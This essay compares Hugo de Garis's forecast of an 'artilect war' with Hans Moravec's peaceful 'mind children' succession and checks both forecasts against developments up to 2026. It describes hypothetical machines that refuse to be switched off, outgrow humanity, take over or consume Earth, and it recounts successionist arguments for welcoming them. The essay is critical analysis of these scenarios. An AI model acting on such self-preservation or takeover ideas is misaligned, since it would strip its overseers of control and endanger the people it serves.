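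**The next step of evolution.** In the 1990 paper, de Garis asked whether humanity might have a "moral duty to initiate the next major phase in evolution". The English writer Samuel Butler argued in 1863, four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, that people were creating their own successors in their machines. De Garis did not use Moravec's own contribution, the argument about culture.

De Garis came close to the phrase "mind children" once, in the 2001 manuscript, where he wrote of building an artilect and treating it as "my own child". Moravec called robots children because of what they would keep from their parents. De Garis's reasoning was nearly the opposite. He imagined adding to his own brain until it was the size of an asteroid. His old self would be such a tiny part of the result that it would in effect have died, so he might as well build the artilect from scratch and think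 of it as his offspring. Words like "parents", "children" and "offspring" were also part of his daily work, because researchers use them for evolved circuits.

Hal Finney, an American programmer, summarized a Wired magazine interview with de Garis for a mailing list. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Finney (1997) called the future de Garis described "somewhat similar to Moravec", since the Cosmists escape from Earth. He also noted that Moravec had suggested the machines in space would leave Earth alone for some time while their skills matured, whereas de Garis expected violence much sooner. Finney did not suggest that either man had borrowed from the other.

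By 1990, de Garis had his own argument for why artilects would leave Earth. Each experiment an artilect runs on itself may produce a new, immortal artilect that does not agree to be switched off. As artilects multiply, they use up scarce resources. De Garis saw three options: limit the experiments and stagnate, replace older artilects with newer ones, or migrate into space. He also thought they would find Earth provincial. He could have taken the idea of space as the destination from Moravec, but it was also common in science fiction, which he said he read for its sense of awe.

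**Mind transfer.** The 1990 paper contains nothing about moving minds into machines. If de Garis had taken his ideas from *Mind Children*, we might expect some trace of the robot surgeon that performs such a transfer in that book. In the 2001 manuscript, de Garis thought it might be possible to scan a whole brain by about 2020, but he was mainly interested in the scan as a research tool. Neuroscientists could copy it, run tests on it and pass on what they learned to the people building artilects. He discussed scanning as a way for people to live on only after it was suggested by a reader who had found the idea in *Discover* magazine. He agreed that many people would want it for the immortality. The magazine may have got the idea from Moravec, in which case it reached de Garis third-hand.

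De Garis's 1990 paper leaves out the surgeon from *Mind Children*, but that does not prove he hadn't read the book. His reference list includes *The Enchanted Loom* (1981) by the astronomer Robert Jastrow, which ends by imagining human minds living inside computers, and the paper doesn't use that idea either. If de Garis had read Jastrow to the end, he knew about mind transfer from a source other than Moravec.

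### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, places both men in a movement he calls "Apocalyptic AI", with Moravec as its founder and de Garis as a supporting author. In his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci argues that popular writing on robotics and artificial intelligence repeats the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In that pattern, the believer feels trapped in a flawed world and a weak body, and looks forward to a perfect world and a purified body.

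Much of de Garis's writing fits this description. He called Earth a "prison", complained that human bodies and minds are too primitive to leave it, and wanted Cosmism to be a religion for scientists. He fits it less well on the question of who is saved. Moravec at least offered people a way into the new world by uploading, but de Garis's Cosmists would risk dying out so that artilects could have it.

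Geraci's comparison is good evidence that de Garis and Moravec belong to the same tradition, but it can't show that one borrowed from the other. The pattern is some two thousand years older than both men, and any two writers who grew up around Christianity could have absorbed it separately. Calling Moravec the founder means that he came first and had more influence on the movement. To show that he influenced de Garis in particular, we would need some sign that de Garis had read him and used what he read.

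### The war as de Garis's own idea

De Garis did not claim to have originated the idea that machines would overtake people. He wrote that a growing number of researchers were saying so, but that he was "the only one so far who is saying" that it would probably lead to a major war. He readily claimed credit for other ideas in the same manuscript, calling himself the father of evolvable hardware, saying that he had invented the term and concept of evolutionary engineering, and describing his arguments for Cosmism as the first of their kind. He would probably have claimed the rise of the machines too if he had thought it was his idea.

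De Garis also used his own vocabulary. According to World Wide Words, a website about word origins, he apparently coined "artilect" and seems to have invented "intelligist", his word for an AI researcher. He had earlier made up a set of terms for his 1980s campaign against the expectation that men should support their wives, during which he appeared in the media more than 150 times. He wrote that the campaign had taught him he could push a new ideology. The lack of Moravec's terms in his writing is therefore only weak evidence that he hadn't read Moravec, since he would probably have renamed anything he borrowed.

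De Garis did not get the idea of a war from Moravec, who did not expect one. His own comparisons were with 20th-century history. Besides the quarrel over capital, he pointed in the 1990 paper to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, very few of whom thought hard about nuclear war just after the uranium atom was split. He thought AI researchers were in a similar position.

The artilect war may well have been new as a forecast by a working AI researcher, but the story was more than a century old. In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a professor persuades the country that machines are destined to supplant the human race. The "machinists" and "anti-machinists" fight a civil war that is said to have killed half the population, and the anti-machinists win.

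## Why one expects war and the other does not

Like the professor in *Erewhon*, Moravec publicly predicted that machines would supplant the human race, but he expected hardly anyone to take up arms over it. He and de Garis both thought machines would outgrow humanity, and Moravec even thought they would eventually consume Earth. Their disagreement was mostly about people. They differed over whether the machines would be family, whether people could join them, whether distance would keep the two sides apart, and whether opponents would have the will and the time to organize.

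### Family or mosquitoes

In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) wrote that intelligent machines would learn our skills and "share our goals and values". He expected this partly because robots would learn everything they knew from people, and partly because people would choose which robots to buy and would not buy ones that frightened them. He told Platt that customers would first decide whether they wanted a cleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that talks like a person and claims to be conscious. The last model would add intelligence, and would explain why something its owner wanted to do was a bad idea, "because it loves you".

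De Garis accepted the early part of this. He thought manufacturers would give the first artilects "warm-fuzzy characteristics" and that the public would adore them, but he doubted the friendliness would last once the machines were far above human level. He compared humans to mosquitoes. A mosquito consists of billions of cells, each as intricate as a city, and no 20th-century scientist could have built one, yet people swat it anyway. An artilect could likewise know exactly how remarkable humans are and still not care what happens to them.

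Several readers thought this too gloomy, and de Garis answered them under the heading of a "sweetness and light" scenario. One pointed out that humans have evolved past apes without wanting to exterminate them, and suggested treating artilects with respect instead of as slaves. De Garis called this naive because it relied on trust, and cited how humans treat cows, pigs and ducks. He also thought any period of equality would be very short, since an artilect that matched a human might be a genius an hour later.

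The comparison with apes gives little support for optimism. Nobody set out to exterminate them, but every species of great ape is now endangered, mostly because people wanted the forest or the meat. Still, Moravec has a good answer to the mosquito comparison. Mosquitoes had no say in what humans would care about, whereas people would shape the first robots and get rid of the ones they disliked. The disagreement is then about whether values chosen at the start would survive many rounds of redesign. De Garis thought that evolved circuits made this impossible to guarantee, and Moravec himself expected the built-in laws to fade in space.

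But even if Moravec is right about the machines, the war could still happen. De Garis's argument requires only that many people believe artilects might be hostile and find that risk intolerable. Kinship between humans and machines would prevent war only if the Terrans were convinced of it beforehand, and they would have to take the word of the people building the machines.

### Joining the machines

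In his 1994 talk, Moravec proposed letting people who stayed on Earth improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan "within broad human bounds". Anyone who wanted more, including those who wanted to become machines, would have to become an Ex and leave. He thought voters might even let people hedge by keeping one copy of themselves at home, altered to prefer staying, while a bolder copy emigrated. This is clever politics, because it gives the people most likely to fight for the machines what they want and removes them from Earth.

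Many of de Garis's readers suggested a more ambitious version of the idea to him, in which everyone gradually became part machine and no humans were left to fight the artilects. A man who heard him lecture at the University of Melbourne put it as "they become us and we become them". De Garis replied that this could work only if all of humanity changed at the same rate. Rich countries could afford the change sooner than poor ones, and he expected millions of people, perhaps billions, to refuse it. Those who refused would hate the Cyborgs as much as they hated the artilects.

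He supported this with a calculation. Suppose someone adds a few cubic centimetres of artificial brain to their own. The implant contains about 10^24 atoms, each storing one bit and switching 10^15 times a second, which makes 10^39 bits per second. He put the natural brain at 10^16. So the implant would outperform the brain it was meant to assist by a factor of:

10^39 ÷ 10^16 = 10^23

Even if the implant were a thousand times smaller, a speck that a doctor could inject, it would still be 10^20 times ahead of the human brain. De Garis imagined a mother who adds such a "grain of sugar" to her newborn's brain. Nearly all of the child's thinking would then be artilect thinking, and he wrote that she had in effect killed her baby and was left with an "artilect in human disguise". He also considered a Cyborg who kept growing to the size of an asteroid. The original brain had 10^10 neurons and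 the finished machine had 10^40 components, so he concluded that nobody could tell it from an artilect built from scratch.

Comparing neurons with atoms understates the human part, because one neuron does far more than one atom. De Garis elsewhere allowed a trillion bits to simulate each neuron. At that rate the ratio falls from 10^30 to 10^18, which still leaves the human part negligible.

A worse problem is that the calculation measures processing power, not control. A thermostat is a tiny part of a heating system, yet it sets the temperature. Moravec's robot companies work in much the same way, with simple modules setting the goals. If a Cyborg could be built like that, its human wishes might occupy a trillionth of the machine and still direct the rest. Neither man knew whether such an arrangement would be stable, but de Garis wrongly treats his arithmetic as ruling it out.

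De Garis conceded that while artilects were still small, the human and artificial parts of a Cyborg might contribute about equally. He also thought the Terrans might object less to a scanned human brain running on a computer than to a pure artilect, as long as the human component dominated.

De Garis's political argument survives these concessions because frightened people cannot tell whose brain has been altered. He thought that Cyborgs who looked like ordinary people would make the Terrans more paranoid, and he wrote in the 2008 paper that the Cyborgs' growing presence in daily life would make the Terrans strike first sooner. Moravec had also worried about secret conversions, and his remedy was to make conversion legal for people who accepted exile. That works only if the people left behind are content to let the exiles live.

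### The quarrel over space

In both men's scenarios, the machines leave Earth. Moravec expected a temporary stability to follow. De Garis, according to Finney's 1997 summary, expected the Terrans to pursue the Cosmists into space "with intent to destroy", so the Cosmists would have to develop weapons as fast as they could.

Moravec expected calm because space has plenty of sunlight and raw material, and because he thought superintelligent beings would usually prefer a deal or a merger to a battle. He told Platt that fighting wastes energy and that "a third entity can eat the pieces". He also expected the law-abiding robot companies to defend Earth against threats from space, since lawmakers could extend the police clauses in the companies' programming to cover the whole planet.

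Moravec also said openly that when a company failed and left its research division unsupervised in space, the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". A Terran politician could quote that as an argument for attacking at once. Moravec expected the wildlife to take Earth eventually, so he was offering people on Earth a delay. He seems to have assumed that they would enjoy the delay without thinking much about how it would end.

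De Garis also considered peaceful endings. In the 2001 manuscript, he listed eight ways humanity might avoid a catastrophe and explained why he doubted each one. He asked readers to write to him if they could think of a better one, so that he might sleep better.

| How humanity might escape | Why de Garis doubted it |
|---|---|
| The Terrans quickly kill a few million Cosmists | Both sides would see the conflict coming and prepare |
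| People get used to artilects, which then leave Earth | Terran leaders would not accept the risk |
| Cosmism becomes so unpopular that it dies out | A few hundred diehards could still build artilects |
| Everyone becomes a Cyborg | Millions would refuse, and countries would change at different speeds |
| The Cosmists escape into deep space and die there | They would plan too carefully, and the Terrans would hunt them down |
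| The Cosmists escape and build artilects, which leave the solar system | The Terrans would catch the Cosmists first |
| The Cosmists escape, but their artilects die out or kill each other | The Terrans would not gamble on it |
| Alien super-artilects destroy the new artilects | They would be more likely to help the artilects than the humans |

Two of de Garis's scenarios come close to Moravec's view. In one, the artilects ignore people and leave, which he called "definitely a plausible scenario". In the other, the Cosmists get away and their artilects then depart, which he wrote "might just be the one that happens in reality". His objection in both cases was that responsible leaders could not risk humanity's survival on the artilects staying away, not that the artilects would come back and attack. The 2008 paper uses the same reasoning. Its Terran politicians hope the artilects will leave,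 but prepare to exterminate the Cosmists in case the artilects stay.

De Garis's reason for thinking that the Cosmists would not get away makes the rest of his forecast harder to support. He argued that billions of people on Earth would eventually out-invent a small band of fugitives. They could build an uncrewed missile that would catch the fleeing ship by accelerating harder than human passengers can survive. But then only a few hundred people would die and the Terrans would win with very few losses, which is the outcome he dismissed at the top of his list. For billions to die, the Cosmists must be strong enough to devastate Earth yet too weak to escape from it. His main story arranges this by giving the asteroid colony secret weapons. That balance of forces is possible but rather specific, yet he presents gigadeath as the result of nearly every scenario.

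### Who would resist, and how soon

In his talks and interviews, Moravec described little organized resistance. When Platt asked about people who did not love the rolling boulder of progress, Moravec answered that "they'll get used to it" and would enjoy the wealth. He thought he had no more influence over the boulder than a mosquito pushing at it. In the 1994 talk, he argued that prosperity would remove most of the instinctive triggers of aggression. Cheap robots would deal with the remaining troublemakers as guards and detectives, and robot doctors could rebuild a victim from fragments.

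In a panel discussion with Bill Joy, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, Moravec attributed people's apprehension largely to fear of change and rated the possibility of stopping the new technologies at "essentially zero". His reason was again competition. He recalled that when Japan was beating American manufacturers in the 1980s, they told themselves to "automate, emigrate, or evaporate".

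He also compared society's defences to an immune system. Dynamite is everywhere, and people have learned to cope with it. If someone released an engineered disease, a thousand times as many people would work on a cure as had worked on the disease. This is reassuring about threats that leave most people alive and come from opponents no cleverer than the defenders, but the Terrans would fear a threat that met neither condition.

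De Garis agreed with much of Moravec's economic argument. He expected almost every institution to want its computers to be "just a little smarter", and he called this "creeping Cosmism". He thought weapons laboratories would be the last to stop. Worried researchers would resign, leaving a higher proportion of Cosmists behind, and governments would protect the laboratories even from an angry majority of their own citizens. He also agreed that much of the fear would be irrational. He listed fear of difference among the Terrans' main arguments and traced it to ancestors who had good reason to be startled by a snake.

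Moravec expected the fear to pass because he thought it irrational. De Garis thought it made no difference whether the fear was well founded, because several billion frightened people would be a political force either way. Everyday experience favors Moravec, since people have got used to many machines that alarmed them at first. De Garis knew this, and wrote that humans are "incredibly adaptable" and would learn to live with a constant threat, so his scenario needs a disaster to end their complacency.

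The war de Garis expects would also need time to develop. One reader asked him what would happen if artilects improved so fast that they settled the question themselves, before the Cosmists and Terrans had finished arguing. De Garis wrote that of all the questions he received, this one "made me think the most". He called the years between the first signs of intelligence in artilects and the start of their explosive growth the *climbing time*. He thought the public would need five to ten years to react, so if the climbing time lasted less than about five years, there would probably be no artilect war, though artilects might still fight humans.

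De Garis expected the climb in machine intelligence to last at least ten years, or decades according to another passage, and to begin no earlier than 2030. He reasoned that the brain is a jumble of parts added over a very long evolution, so neuroscientists would have to work it out piece by piece, and engineers would copy each piece as it became clear. In his scenario, the slow climb also gave spaceflight time to become cheap enough for the Cosmists to leave Earth. He admitted that he was assuming gradual progress and might be wrong.

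The speed of progress cannot explain why Moravec left out the war that de Garis expects. Moravec's four generations of robots take about 40 years to go from reptile to human intelligence, which is ample time for the political parties, bans and assassinations in de Garis's scenario. Moravec thought people would use those decades to buy better robots rather than to organize against them.

### The forecasts in 2026

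AI has advanced faster in language and reasoning than either man expected. In 1999 Moravec forecast that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. In 2001 de Garis doubted that artilects would reach human-level intelligence within 50 years. By 2026 AI systems could write complex software and prove new mathematical theorems from instructions in plain English.

AI has also developed by a different route from the one either man expected. De Garis thought engineers would have to copy the brain, and Moravec expected reasoning to come last, after movement. The systems that now write software and prove theorems learned mainly from text and have no bodies.

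This affects the climbing time most directly. If we count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, de Garis's five years run out in late 2027 and ten years in late 2032. That starting point is a judgment call, since de Garis never said what would count as a first sign of intelligence. It is therefore too early to apply his rule. But a short climb is harder to rule out than it was in 2001, because he had expected engineers to wait for neuroscientists to explain the brain, and they went ahead without that explanation.

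Organized opposition has also appeared. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, but it has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason magazine, November 2026).

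The bill counts against Moravec's expectation that people would simply get used to the machines, and it resembles the ban de Garis foresaw on intelligence above a safe level. It is weak evidence about whether the war de Garis predicted will happen, because introducing a bill is ordinary politics, and a ban that passed and held would avert the war in a way he thought unrealistic. The bill also doesn't test Moravec's claim that stopping the technology is impossible, because it has not passed.

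De Garis was right that some eminent researchers would welcome successors, a view that critics now call successionism. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2025 interview that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans was inevitable. He thought people could choose to see the machines as their offspring and be proud of them, or to be horrified. Moravec talks about machines in a similar way. Sutton has not proposed trading billions of lives for an artilect, and his views don't show whether anyone would fight for one.

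Moravec's expectation of peace depends on the robot economy supporting everybody, and his early evidence for this was poor. In 1995 he told Platt that European unemployment was around 15%, that it would essentially never reverse, and that the age of universal subsidy was already beginning. Thirty years later the rate in the European Union was about 6%. Most people still live on wages, so nobody knows whether people retired by robots would be as placid as he imagined. The question of kinship is even further from being settled, because it concerns what machines would value after redesigning themselves many times with no people around, and no machine has done that.
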